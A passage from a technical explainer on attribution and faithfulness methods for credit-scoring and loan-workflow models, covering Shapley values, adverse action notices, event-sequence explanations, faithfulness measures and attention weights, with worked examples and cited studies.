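The contributions in each column add up exactly to the gap. A single contribution can exceed the total because other factors counted in the applicant's favour. The similar group gives more practical advice, since the applicant can pay down a card but cannot undo a late payment. But a characteristic contributes nothing if the reference shares it with the applicant, so a lender could keep any factor out of its notices, including one it would rather not disclose, by comparing applicants only with people who share it. That is a good reason to prefer the broad group, at least where the notice is meant to deter discrimination.

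### Conditional weight of evidence

Sudjianto and Burakov designed another measure that needs no approved reference. Scorecard developers have long given each category of a characteristic a weight of evidence, the logarithm of the ratio of its share among defaulters to its share among non-defaulters. Everyone in the category gets the same value, whereas conditional weight of evidence is specific to the applicant. It measures how much the log-odds of default change when one learns a characteristic after knowing the rest of the record. Suppose that 10% of people with the same remaining record default, and that the applicant's card data raise the figure to 20%. The odds go from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and the conditional weight of evidence is ln 2.25 = 0.81.

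For the applicant in the table above, late payments had a conditional weight of 2.01 and revolving credit 1.05, so both signaled higher risk whichever reference group the lender used. Conditional weights can also reveal effects that change direction. In the simulation, a young credit file raised the risk of people who used little of their credit and lowered it for people who used a lot. The researchers built this pattern into the simulation, so it isn't evidence about real borrowers. Among the people for whom file age mattered, the ordinary weight of evidence had the right sign for only 28%, while a conditional estimate based on similar records had it for 94%.

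These numbers describe how defaults occur in a population, but a notice has to describe the lender's score, so the researchers stress that a lender can't copy them into one. The numbers also don't add up to a total. If two inputs record the same late payment, each has a conditional weight of zero, because the other already reveals it. Averaging over all orders, as in the Shapley formula, makes the weights add up but brings back the problem with correlated inputs. When the researchers removed the direct effect of instalment debt from their simulated formula, its conditional weight became exactly zero. Its order-averaged weight for refused applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, because people under financial stress tend to owe more on such loans. A list of reasons based on that average could include a factor with no effect on the decision.

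### What the law settles

The official comments on Regulation B allow lenders to cite only factors they actually scored, which rules out crediting an input just because it is correlated with one the model uses. The comments do not prescribe Shapley values or any other method. Of the two references they accept, the average near the pass mark is more like the random group of narrow passes than the hand-picked group of similar ones. Neither accepted reference resembles a profile with a risk of 1.6%, and the comments do not specify how close the results of a method using that profile would have to come to those of an accepted method.

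The comments give no guidance on joint effects, which cannot arise when each factor has its own points. Shanklin and colleagues see reasons for and against dividing a joint effect among the factors involved. Dividing it avoids counting it twice, but notices are meant to help applicants find errors and improve their records, which is a reason to list the factors whose correction would matter most. Since a notice need not state amounts, the applicant sees only which factors were listed, and cannot tell that two others were left out because a larger effect was divided between them.

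These gaps let a lender choose the reference or grouping that yields the least awkward reasons. To guard against this, the lender can fix both before scoring any applicant and have the validator approve them. Sarpong and Commey propose that researchers who report attributions also disclose the assumptions behind them, including the reference and the treatment of absent inputs. A bank could do the same in its documentation.

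In the European Union, a ranking of contributions probably gives refused applicants less than they can ask for, because it is not the kind of counterfactual the Court of Justice suggested. A contribution of 1.925 for credit age does not show how many more years of history the applicant needed, or whether more years alone would have been enough. To find out, the bank has to change the data and run the model again.

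## Attribution for sequences: which steps of a loan case moved the prediction

An applicant's income appears once in a credit application, but a loan case has a new activity and time at every event. An explanation of a workflow model's prediction therefore has to identify both what mattered and when. Shapley values can still divide the prediction among contributors, but the analyst must first decide what counts as one contributor and what input replaces it when it is left out, and both choices are harder for a sequence than for a scorecard.

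### Too many combinations, in a fixed order

If each of the 11 events in Jansen's file has four attributes, the model has 44 inputs, and exact Shapley values would take about 18 trillion (2⁴⁴) predictions. Treating each event as a single input cuts this to 2,048 (2¹¹), but the average case in the 2017 log has 38 events and would still need about 275 billion (2³⁸).

Shapley values estimated by sampling can be unstable for long sequences. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) explained the predictions of a recurrent network that detects criminals taking over bank accounts. A recurrent network reads events one at a time and carries a running summary forward. The median sequence had about 139 events, and they sampled 32,000 of its 2¹³⁹ combinations of events. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the Shapley values was 1.71 times their mean.

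Their remedy was to merge old events. They split the sequence into an older and a newer block, calculate the older block's contribution from just four predictions, and move the split back in time until that contribution falls below a threshold. At the threshold they chose, the median sequence shrank to 14 contributors and the ratio fell to 0.98, which is still high. The method suits fraud, where the last few events usually reveal the crime. In a loan case, it could hide influential early events, because an old block's total can be near zero when one event raises the prediction and another lowers it.

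Shapley values can also miss the effect of order. Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, give an example in which someone draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise, and gloves count only as a left-right pair. The sequence is worth nothing, and removing items never changes that, so every Shapley value is zero. Yet the hats would have been worth 9 if the bag had come first.

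OrdShap moves each element to every possible position, shuffles the others, and calculates its contribution at each position. The average over positions measures the effect of the element itself, and the slope of a line fitted through the contributions measures the effect of its position. For loans, this would separate the effect of a phone call from the effect of making it late. But most shuffles of a loan case would produce histories that could never occur. A bank would need the extension that Hill and colleagues describe for data in which some elements must stay in order.

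### Units of explanation

Researchers who apply Shapley values to event logs have chosen very different contributors. The options for Jansen's file on day 14 compare as follows.

| Unit | Example of a finding | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One event | The third call raised the prediction | 2,048 |
| One attribute in all events | The time between events raised it | 16 |
| One attribute of one event | The five-day wait before the third call raised it | about 18 trillion |
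| One phase | The calls together raised it | 8 |

The first three units can complement one another. In one fraud case from Bento and colleagues, the model's score was 0.84. The transaction under review contributed almost nothing (0.001), while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed the most (0.48). In another case, with a score of 0.57, a single value, the unusually large amount of the latest transfer, contributed 0.21. The attribute view showed that the model relied heavily on the client's age, which an analyst looking only at events would have missed. A later audit found that the model raised more false alarms for older clients.

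Explanations at the finest level, one attribute of one event, can be hard to interpret. *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (Galanti, Coma-Puig and colleagues, 2020) used this unit to explain predictions about account closures at an Italian bank. The model had a separate input, set to 1 or 0, for every possible value of an attribute, so the absence of a value could contribute to a prediction. For one running case, the model predicted a little over two days until completion. The listed reasons were that the previous event was not a particular kind of closure request and that the employee responsible for it was not in the back office. Both may be accurate, but a case handler could do little with them.

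Attribution can also be given to a pattern, such as "an offer followed by a call more than four days later". Vazifehdoostirani, Buliga and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-oriented local explanation using context-aware process patterns*, generate variants of a case, find recurring sequences of activities, and attach conditions on time, staff or data that help separate the outcomes. They then fit a simple model to the patterns, much as LIME does with single inputs. Adding the conditions improved the simple model's accuracy by 2% to 20%, depending on the log. Finding patterns is slow, so they had to reduce the 2017 loan log from 31,413 cases to 1,153 for that step.

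### Finding the phases of a case

Sahatova and colleagues divide a case into phases automatically and treat each phase as one contributor. They first count how often each activity directly follows each other activity in the log, and convert the counts into transition probabilities. If activity b follows activity a with probability T, they give the step from a to b a penalty of −log T, so rarer steps get larger penalties. Steps that never occur in the log get a fixed penalty.

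A phase costs the sum of the steps inside it. The algorithm chooses the boundaries, or change points, that minimise

(total cost of all phases) + β × (number of change points)

where β sets the price of an extra boundary. The researchers try several values of β and keep the one that best balances a low cost against few boundaries.

Suppose a case has four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7, and β is 1.5. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.22, 2.30 and 0.36, so the total for a single phase is 2.99. A boundary at the third step removes that step's 2.30, because the step now lies between two phases and belongs to neither, and adds β. The total falls to 0.69 + 1.5 = 2.19, so the algorithm cuts there. Cutting at any other step would remove less than the 1.5 it adds. With this objective, the search amounts to cutting at every step whose probability is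 below e^−β, here 0.22.

The algorithm therefore places phase boundaries at unusual steps, and a bank employee might place them elsewhere. If almost every accepted application leads straight to an offer, the algorithm keeps the acceptance and the offer in one phase. A rare detour in the middle of the document check would split that check into two phases.

After finding the phases, the researchers apply Kernel SHAP to them. To remove a phase, they replace each of its events with a reference event that has the most common activity in the training data and the average of each numerical attribute.

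### Jansen's three phases

Suppose a fourth call on day 19 also fails to produce a signed offer, and the predicted chance of cancellation rises from 0.70 to 0.80. A bank employee divides the file into three parts (application, offer and calls) and runs the model on all eight combinations of these parts.

| Phases present | Predicted chance of cancellation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Application | 0.45 |
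| Offer | 0.50 |
| Calls | 0.55 |
| Application and offer | 0.55 |
| Application and calls | 0.60 |
| Offer and calls | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.80 |

The application adds 0.05 whatever else is present, so its Shapley value is 0.05. The offer adds 0.10 if it enters before the calls and 0.20 if it enters after them. Each happens in half of all orders, so the offer's value is the average, 0.15. The calls add 0.15 if they enter before the offer and 0.25 if they enter after it, so their value is 0.20. The three values add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.80 and the starting point.

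That starting point is the model's output for a case made up entirely of reference events. No real case looks like that, so the output differs from 0.33, the share of cancelled cases in the log.

The offer and the calls together raise the prediction by 0.35, which is 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley values split this extra 0.10 evenly. A bank could instead add the phases only in the order in which they happened, which would give the application 0.05, the offer 0.10 and the calls 0.25. This method makes sense because nobody can call about an offer before it exists, but it assigns the whole extra 0.10 to the later phase. The handler should know which method the bank uses, because the calls look slightly more important than the offer under Shapley values and much more important under the ordered method.

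A phase's value can also hide differences between its steps. For example, the value of 0.20 doesn't show whether the first call lowered the prediction and the next three raised it.

### Tests on simulated and real loans

Sahatova and colleagues first tested whether the algorithm places boundaries correctly, using a simulator of a fictional loan process. In one sample, the true change point was a decision not to contact headquarters, after which the cases ended in cancellation. In the other, the true change points were the contact with headquarters and the calculation of an offer, and the cases ended in acceptance.

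| Simulated cases | Share of detected boundaries that were correct | Share of true boundaries found |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled, one change point | 88% | 93% |
| Accepted, two change points | 86% | 91% |

This is a good result for the segmentation, but the simulation did not test whether the Shapley values of the phases were right.

The researchers trained a recurrent network on the 2017 log to predict from a case's first 30 events whether it would end in acceptance or cancellation. After they removed cases in which an event had already revealed the outcome, the network reached an AUC of 0.85. The algorithm divided the 30 events into six to nine phases on average. Eight phases have 256 possible combinations, compared with about a billion for 30 single events.

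To test the explanations, they took the phases with the largest Shapley values, up to 40% of the events, replaced them with average values, and measured the relative change in the prediction. They then did the same with the phases ranked as unimportant. If an explanation is good, the first change is large and the second is small. For comparison, they also explained single events and used an existing method that groups events without considering the process.

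| Predicted outcome | Unit | Change after replacing important parts | Change after replacing unimportant parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | Single events | 0.83 | 0.005 |
| | Existing grouping method | 0.77 | 0.005 |
| | Phases | 0.77 | 0.008 |
| Accepted | Single events | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| | Existing grouping method | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| | Phases | 1.28 | 0.23 |

(Changes above 1 are possible because the model gives cases it expects to succeed a chance of cancellation near zero, which can easily double.)

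The researchers conclude that explanations by event are slightly more faithful than explanations by phase. Their data support this for predicted cancellations. For predicted acceptances, explanations by phase did better on both measures, although the results varied widely from case to case. The evidence for their own boundaries over the existing grouping method is weaker. The two did about equally well on the important parts, and the new method was clearly better only on the unimportant parts of predicted acceptances.

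The explanations were easy to understand. Phases in which staff completed and validated the application pushed predictions toward acceptance. In cancelled cases, phases with repeated offers pushed predictions toward cancellation, and the last offer often had the largest effect. Accepted cases that the model wrongly predicted would fail often contained several offers too. Sahatova and colleagues suggest that repeated offers may indicate a bottleneck. As with the repeated calls, these attributions do not show that the offers cause the cancellations.

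The method needs a process with a moderate number of recurring steps. A Dutch municipality's log of permit applications had 283 kinds of activity, most of them rare. The algorithm cut the 30 events into about 13 phases of two events each, and these divisions were too specific to each case to compare with others.

Since the method uses only the model's outputs, a bank could apply it to a transformer without changes. But the results above come from a recurrent network, so the bank would have to repeat the tests.

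### Histories that could not have happened

Of the eight histories in Jansen's example, only the complete one could have occurred. The prediction of 0.55 for the calls alone comes from a history in which eight identical reference events are followed by four calls about an offer the bank never made. The training data contained nothing like it, so the network's output for it may be arbitrary, yet that output affects the Shapley values of all three phases.

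Counterfactuals have the same weakness, but researchers have done more to fix it there. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an estate agency whose model predicts that a rental application will fail. The agency allows a manual check only after an automatic one, and staff must use the same channel, such as phone or email, throughout a case. Of five altered histories that would change the prediction, one puts the manual check first and two mix channels, which leaves two that the agency could have produced.

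The researchers write such rules in a formal logic. The first is "no manual check until an automatic check". A computer can translate each rule into a small machine that reads a history step by step and accepts or rejects it. Their search program starts with many altered histories, keeps the best, combines them and changes some steps at random. It allows a change only if the machine still accepts the history, so every result obeys the rules. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024), an earlier study of the same idea, reports that adding such rules did not worsen the counterfactuals on the usual quality measures.

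Even a possible history may be useless to staff. One of the two histories that survived in the estate agency example differs from the original only in its last step, where the customer sends the documents instead of booking an appointment. The equivalent for Jansen would be telling staff that the prediction would fall if Jansen returned the signed offer, which any handler already knows.

### Responsibility of single events

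Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, look for the events that would have had to be different for the model to predict another outcome. They compare the case with other complete cases instead of removing events from it, which avoids creating impossible histories. Some of these cases are real, and others come from a simulator that learned from the log which event tends to follow which.

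For each comparison case with a different prediction, the algorithm finds the shortest opening sequence of events such that every known case starting with that sequence has that different prediction. The events where the original case differs from this sequence form a candidate cause. The algorithm discards the candidate if a smaller set of changes would also have altered the prediction. Each event in a remaining set of n events gets a responsibility of 1/(1 + n), and an event that belongs to several sets keeps its highest value.

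Suppose the log contains cases that match Jansen's up to the first call, after which the customer returns a signed offer, and that the model predicts success for all of them. Replacing the second call with a signed offer is then enough to change the prediction, so the second call gets a responsibility of 1/2. If changing the prediction required replacing two events, each would get 1/3. These values rank events but do not add up to the prediction. They also depend on changes in the predicted outcome, so an event that raised the chance of cancellation from 0.70 to 0.80 might get a responsibility of zero.

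"Causal" here refers to the cause of the model's prediction, not of the customer's choice.

Yaacov and colleagues tested their tool on 22 prediction tasks, six of them from the Dutch loan logs. The predictors were a simple neural network with no memory for sequences and gradient-boosted trees. They explained ten cases per task, ten times each. They measured stability across the runs on a scale up to 1, the share of a case's events needed to determine the prediction, and the time per explanation. The results for predicting cancellation were as follows.

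| Log and predictor | Stability: new tool / LIME | Share of events needed: new tool / LIME | Seconds: new tool / LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, neural network | 0.98 / 0.63 | 17% / 50% | 16 / 2 |
| 2012, trees | 0.98 / 0.91 | 16% / 39% | 15 / 3 |
| 2017, neural network | 0.99 / 0.85 | 33% / 63% | 84 / 2 |
| 2017, trees | 0.99 / 0.93 | 28% / 51% | 83 / 4 |

Kernel SHAP ran out of memory on all six loan tasks. It used a separate input for each activity at each position in the case, which could mean 4,680 inputs for the 2017 log, with its 26 activities and up to 180 events. The problem was more the choice of unit than Shapley values themselves, since the same method ran without trouble on the 2017 log when the units were phases.

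The new tool was more stable than LIME on five of the six loan tasks with the trees and on all six with the neural network. A stable explanation can still be wrong, though, and the researchers leave tests against known correct explanations to future work. The neural network's 99% accuracy on these tasks also suggests that the cases included late events that nearly gave the outcome away. Predictions for such cases are easier to explain than one made on day 14. The tool also uses only the names and order of activities, so it could not attribute anything to the five-day wait before Jansen's third call.

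### Shapley values inside a transformer

A transformer can remove an event more cleanly, because its attention mechanism can skip the event without needing a replacement. In the earlier example, the call's attention weights were 0.09 on the submission, 0.67 on the offer and 0.24 on itself. Setting the offer's score to minus infinity before the softmax step makes its weight exactly 0 and raises the other two to 0.27 and 0.73, so no information from the offer reaches the call.

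An ordinary transformer might still behave strangely when events are missing. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) therefore hide each group of inputs with 50% probability during training, so that the model learns to predict from any subset. To explain a prediction, they run the model on every combination of groups, which gives exact Shapley values for that model and grouping without random sampling.

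SHAPformer was tested on forecasts of electricity demand in part of Germany, using 13 groups of inputs such as the demand on each of the past seven days, the temperature and the holidays. An explanation took 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for a common sampling method applied to an ordinary transformer. SHAPformer's average forecast error was about 1% higher than the ordinary transformer's, and it took roughly ten times as long to train.

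On artificial data with known contributions, SHAPformer's ranking of the inputs was close to correct and gave almost no weight to two inputs of pure noise, but it underestimated the effect of the month. The sampling method was less accurate on the most important inputs. Hertel and colleagues note that the "known" contributions rest on assumptions, including that related inputs should share credit. For a lender, that sharing matters less than it would with other methods, because a model trained with some inputs hidden learns to use either of two related inputs.

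The number of combinations still doubles with every group, so computing exact values for 30 separate events remains impractical. Grouping the events into phases would solve this, because a loan transformer trained in this way would need eight runs with Jansen's three phases and 256 with eight phases.

The bank would have to train its workflow model this way from the start, because the explanation describes the specially trained model, not one already in use. Hiding a phase also does not remove every trace of it. If the four calls stay visible with their dates and their label as calls about an offer, the model can still infer that the bank made an offer.

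Other researchers apply Shapley's formula to attention. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes one group that showed a processed form of attention weights already satisfies the formula, and another that treated the attention paid to each element as the contributor. The first result concerns how attention flows through the network, which may not match how much each step contributes to a predicted chance of cancellation.

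## Faithfulness: whether an explanation describes what the model did

Explaining Jansen's case by phases, by single events or by responsibility gives three different reasons why the workflow model predicts a cancellation. Shanklin and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaved on that particular input.

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person, without being faithful, and vice versa. *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction* (Stevens and De Smedt, 2022) gives the example of a rain forecast explained by "if the grass is green, it will rain". This is easy to follow but does not describe how the forecast was made. Readers of loan notices are much less likely to notice such a mistake. An applicant on a low wage will probably believe "insufficient income", even if the model marked the application down because it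 arrived at night. The true reason would look absurd, so a lender that chose explanations by how convincing they seem would tend to discard the ones that reveal faults in the model.

Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. If Jansen signs the day after the model put the chance of cancellation at 0.80, the prediction looks poor, but an explanation that traces the prediction to the calls may still correctly describe what the model did. A validator who investigates bad predictions depends on explanations that are faithful even when the prediction is wrong.

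An explanation that reproduces the model's predictions may still misdescribe how the model reaches them. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) calls agreement on predictions external fidelity, and agreement on how the model reaches them internal fidelity. For example, the rule "cancelled if unsigned by day 14" might match the workflow model's predictions in 19 cases out of 20, even though the model uses the number of calls and not the date.

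The law requires explanations of how the model reached its decision. In the United States, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually scored, and the Court of Justice of the European Union requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". To show that it meets either standard, a lender needs a way to measure faithfulness.

### Three measures

Most faithfulness measures test whether altering the input x changes the model's output as the explanation implies. Let s(x) be the model's score for the outcome it predicted, such as 0.80 for Jansen's cancellation.

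Infidelity tests an attribution:

infidelity = average of (φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here I is the change made to the input, φᵀI is the fall in the score predicted from the attribution φ, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. Zero is the best result. Jansen's three phases had Shapley values of 0.05 for the application, 0.15 for the offer and 0.20 for the calls. Removing the application lowers the score by 0.05, which matches its Shapley value. Removing the offer lowers it by 0.20 and removing the calls by 0.25, so the Shapley values for those two phases are each 0.05 too small. The average squared error over the three removals is about 0.0017.

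The other two measures test a selection R of inputs that the explanation names as important:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

If a selection of inputs is faithful, those inputs alone should nearly reproduce the model's score, giving low sufficiency, and removing them should lower the score, giving high comprehensiveness.

### How the measures can disagree

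Suppose a workflow model gives a case a 0.90 chance of cancellation because of three signs: (a) the number of unanswered calls, (b) the number of days since the offer, and (c) a second offer. Signs a and b overlap, since both grow while the customer stays silent, but c is separate. One explanation names only a and another names only c.

| Explanation | Score with only this sign | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this sign | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
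|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, unanswered calls | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| c, second offer | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The explanation that names the calls (a) is better on sufficiency because the calls alone almost reproduce the prediction. Deleting them changes little, though, because the days since the offer carry the same information. The explanation that names the second offer (c) is better on comprehensiveness. The second offer can't produce the prediction alone, but no other input carries the same information, so deleting it changes the prediction more.

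Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can also conflict with the other two. They construct a model with four inputs and a score of 20, in which adding an input never lowers the score, so the conflict does not depend on erratic behaviour. They then compare three attributions, selecting the two highest-ranked inputs from each.

| Attribution to the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
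|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions scores best on exactly one measure, so a developer could present any of them as the most faithful by reporting only its most favourable measure.

### Choosing a measure for its purpose

Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone who picks a measure has to justify it by what the explanation is for. They rewrite eight published measures in a common form and find that three choices account for the differences.

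Infidelity depends partly on which removals the test includes. The calculation for Jansen's case removed only one phase at a time. On that test, attributions of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.25 would have an infidelity of zero, better than the Shapley values. But they add up to 0.50, while removing all three phases lowers the prediction by only 0.40. If the test also includes every removal of two or three phases, the average squared error is about 0.0014 for the Shapley values and 0.0029 for the alternative attributions, so the ranking reverses.

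Faithfulness scores also depend on what counts as agreement between the model and the explanation. Suppose an explanation lists an early reply from the customer, and deleting that reply raises the predicted chance of cancellation from 0.80 to 0.90. Comprehensiveness is then −0.10, which counts against the explanation. A related measure, the prediction gap, ignores the direction of the change and gives 0.10 in the explanation's favour. The prediction gap suits explanations that list everything that influenced the model, and comprehensiveness suits those that list reasons for the predicted outcome.

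Faithfulness measures also differ in how they combine results. Infidelity averages squared errors, so it penalises an attribution whose values are all twice as large as they should be. A measure that correlates predicted with actual changes scores that attribution the same as the correct one. Ignoring scale does no harm in a US notice, which need not state how much each factor contributed, but it could mislead a validator who relies on the sizes of the attributions.

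According to Shanklin and colleagues, these choices stay open because a list of reasons can be interpreted in more than one way. Listing "number of calls" could mean that the prediction would have been lower without the calls, or that the calls were enough to produce it. Both are claims about the model's behaviour, and either can be true while the other is false. The researchers therefore distinguish this disagreement from disputes over fairness, where people hold rival ideas of the concept, and from measurement error, where instruments give different readings of one quantity. The form of the explanation, the rules that govern it, and the purposes it serves can settle the choice.

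They apply this to adverse action notices, where all three considerations support a reference near the pass mark but don't settle how to treat joint effects. The researchers leave the other two choices, agreement and combination, to future work. They also show that the reasons the Wells Fargo procedure picks are exactly those that score highest on one version of the correlation measure. A bank could therefore call the procedure maximally faithful, even though the measure has the procedure's own assumptions built in.

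Other researchers draw harsher conclusions from the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues quote one group that found some of these measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios" and another that doubted whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for networks that process graphs.

The example with signs a and c does not support this view. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and a bank can choose which to measure. If signs a and b both stood in for the applicant's age, deleting either would barely move the score, so a validator who relied on comprehensiveness alone could clear a discriminatory model that sufficiency would expose. A better attribution method could not remove the conflict either. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no method can simultaneously satisfy a short list of reasonable properties, including a form of faithfulness.

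The sceptics have a stronger case when the altered inputs are unlike anything the model has seen. Justifying the choice of sufficiency would not make the score for Jansen's calls without an offer any less arbitrary. For event logs, a bank has to justify the measure and also check that the altered cases are realistic enough for the model's outputs on them to be meaningful.

### Tests on models of business processes

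Mehdiyev and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on explaining process predictions and found that most did not formally evaluate their explanations. Only 18 used quantitative or qualitative methods to do so, and two of those used both.

Velmurugan and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on gradient-boosted trees for three logs, one from a factory, one from a hospital and the Dutch lender's from 2012. On the loan log, which they cut to 4,685 cases, the trees predicted whether a loan would not be accepted. The researchers generated ten explanations per case and selected the 10% of inputs that appeared in them most often. They replaced each of these inputs with a random value outside the range that the explanation had identified as influential, rather than deleting it, because the trees fill in missing values automatically. They then measured the average change in the prediction relative to its original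 size.

Most scores fell between about 0.25 and 0.55, which the researchers call low to moderate. A score of 0.4 means that a prediction of 0.80 changed by 0.32 on average. SHAP usually did slightly better than LIME. For many combinations of log and method, the scores were spread almost evenly from case to case, so a bank could not have used a good average to decide which individual explanations to trust. Both methods did worst when a single model handled cases of all lengths and each case was summarised in counts and averages, the set-up that earlier research had found most accurate for predictions.

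These scores may understate how faithful the explanations were. If many inputs carry overlapping information, as calls and waiting days do, changing the top 10% may barely move a prediction even when the explanation ranks the inputs correctly. The researchers did not change unimportant inputs for comparison, so it is hard to say how much the predictions should move.

Sahatova and colleagues made that comparison on the 2017 loan log, where replacing the important phases changed predictions far more than replacing the unimportant ones. The difference was even larger for one of the two outcomes predicted on the Dutch municipality's permit log, where replacing the important phases changed the prediction by 0.97 of its value, compared with 0.007 for the unimportant ones. The explanations on that log were faithful, but the phases differed so much from case to case that the explanations would have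 been of little use to a validator looking for general patterns.

Stevens and De Smedt compared seven models, from logistic regression to neural networks, on thirteen prediction tasks, none involving loans. They ranked the inputs by how much the model's error grew when they scrambled each one, then calculated the correlation between this ranking and the explanation's, where 1 means the same order. A second measure compares how the top ten inputs in each ranking divide among activities, case attributes and event attributes, where 0 means identical divisions. The table gives the results for one municipality's building permits, leaving out the two neural networks, which the researchers explained with attention weights.

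| Model and explanation | AUC | Inputs used, of 389 | Rank correlation | Top-ten mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on yes-or-no rules, own weights | 0.892 | 6 | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| Ordinary logistic regression, own weights | 0.934 | 15 | 0.47 | 2.83 |
| Gradient-boosted trees, SHAP | 0.880 | 135 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| Decision tree with a logistic regression in each branch, own weights | 0.937 | about 224 | 0.37 | 3.74 |
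| Random forest (many trees that vote), SHAP | 0.922 | 342 | 0.34 | 4.24 |

Averaging over the logs, Stevens and De Smedt conclude that more accurate models tend to have less faithful explanations. In this table, the correlation follows the number of inputs more closely than it follows accuracy. The researchers note that a large number of inputs lowers the correlation, which is why they added the second measure.

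Ordinary logistic regression had the second-lowest rank correlation, averaged over the logs, even though its weights are the model and so are necessarily faithful to it. This casts doubt on the test. The two rankings differ because the size of a weight depends partly on the unit of its input, while the scrambling test measures errors against what really happened. An input that strongly affects the predictions without making them more accurate would rank low in that test. The test therefore mixes faithfulness with the model's accuracy, and its results are weak evidence about whether simple or complex models are easier to explain faithfully.

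Yaacov and colleagues tested sufficiency, or whether the events an explanation ranks highest are enough to determine the prediction, using known cases instead of invented histories. They added a case's events one at a time, in the explanation's order of importance, until every case in the data with the same events in the same positions got the same prediction. Rankings that needed fewer events scored better. The predictions below come from a simple neural network.

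| Loan log and predicted outcome | Share of events needed: new tool | Share of events needed: LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, offer accepted | 27% | 37% |
| 2012, offer declined | 18% | 61% |
| 2017, offer accepted | 12% | 32% |
| 2017, offer refused | 16% | 63% |

The new tool did better on all four tasks, but the test is weaker on logs with many different histories. The 31,413 cases in this version of the 2017 log follow 15,846 different sequences, so only a few cases may match a given handful of events, and those can easily share a prediction by chance. SHAP could not run on the loan logs, but it needed fewer events than the new tool on some smaller logs, for example 7% against 22% on one hospital task. The researchers explained only correct predictions, so they have no results for the errors that a validator would most want to understand.

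Another approach is to train the network to explain itself. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) describes networks trained to predict accurately and to give explanations that are both sufficient and short. A much larger share of their explanations passed a check for sufficiency, though their predictions may be moderately less accurate. Like SHAPformer, such a network can explain only its own predictions, not those of a model already in use.

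Velmurugan, Stevens, Sahatova, Yaacov and their colleagues tested tree models, logistic regressions, and recurrent, convolutional and simple neural networks, but no transformers. The closest evidence for transformers is SHAPformer's nearly correct ranking on artificial data, which came from forecasting rather than event logs. A lender could run a similar check with a loan simulator like the one Sahatova and colleagues used. It would build in a known cause of cancellation, train its transformer on the simulated cases, confirm that the model had learned the cause, and see whether the explanations include it. Velmurugan and colleagues caution that a method that succeeds on a model with known workings may still fail on a more complex one, so a good result would not automatically carry over to the transformer the lender trains on real cases.

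## Attention weights: whether they explain a transformer's prediction

The faithfulness tests on loan logs did not include transformers, which seem to need outside explanation methods least because anyone with access to the model can read its attention weights. They could tell a case handler, for example, that the model gives the offer the most weight when it processes the latest call in Jansen's file.

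The argument that attention weights explain a prediction depends on two premises. The first is that the weights are part of the calculation that produces the prediction, whereas SHAP and LIME build their explanations afterwards by running the model on altered inputs. The second is that an event's weight measures how much it contributes to the prediction. If both are true, the events with the largest weights mattered most.

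The weights are certainly part of the calculation. Whether they measure contribution is much more doubtful.

### Weights and values

An attention step multiplies each event's weight by its value, which is the content the event passes on. In a simple case, a prediction depends on two events, and each value is a single number.

| Event | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer sent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
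| Call to the customer | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 |

The call supplies 0.50 of the total of 0.59, or about 85%, even though the offer's attention weight is nine times as large.

If all the values are equal, the weights don't affect the result. With two values of 2, the result is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, and any other weights that add up to 1 also give 2. A chart of the weights would still show most of the weight on the offer.

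Attention weights also don't show whether an input raises or lowers the result. *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (2025), a materials science paper, points out that they are never negative, while a Shapley value can be positive or negative. If the call's value were −5, it would lower the result by 0.50, but its weight would still be 0.1.

### Heads, layers and residual connections

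A real transformer has several heads, which can concentrate on different events. Velioglu and colleagues plotted the weights of all six heads in their model for one loan case. Most events drew mainly on the validation step, but in some heads certain events drew on the sending of the offer. Not all cases followed this pattern. Analysts often average the weights across heads, which can hide these differences. If one head gives the offer a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average of 0.5 matches neither head's weight, and later layers may use the output of only one head.

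Stacking layers makes the weights harder to interpret. After the first layer, the vector at the offer's position also contains information from other events. A large weight on that position in the second layer may therefore mean the model is using information about the application that the first layer moved there.

Each layer also has a residual connection, which adds an event's previous vector to the result of the attention step. Information about an event can therefore pass through a layer even if its attention weight is zero.

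Attention rollout is a common way to allow for layers and residual connections:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_{L−1}

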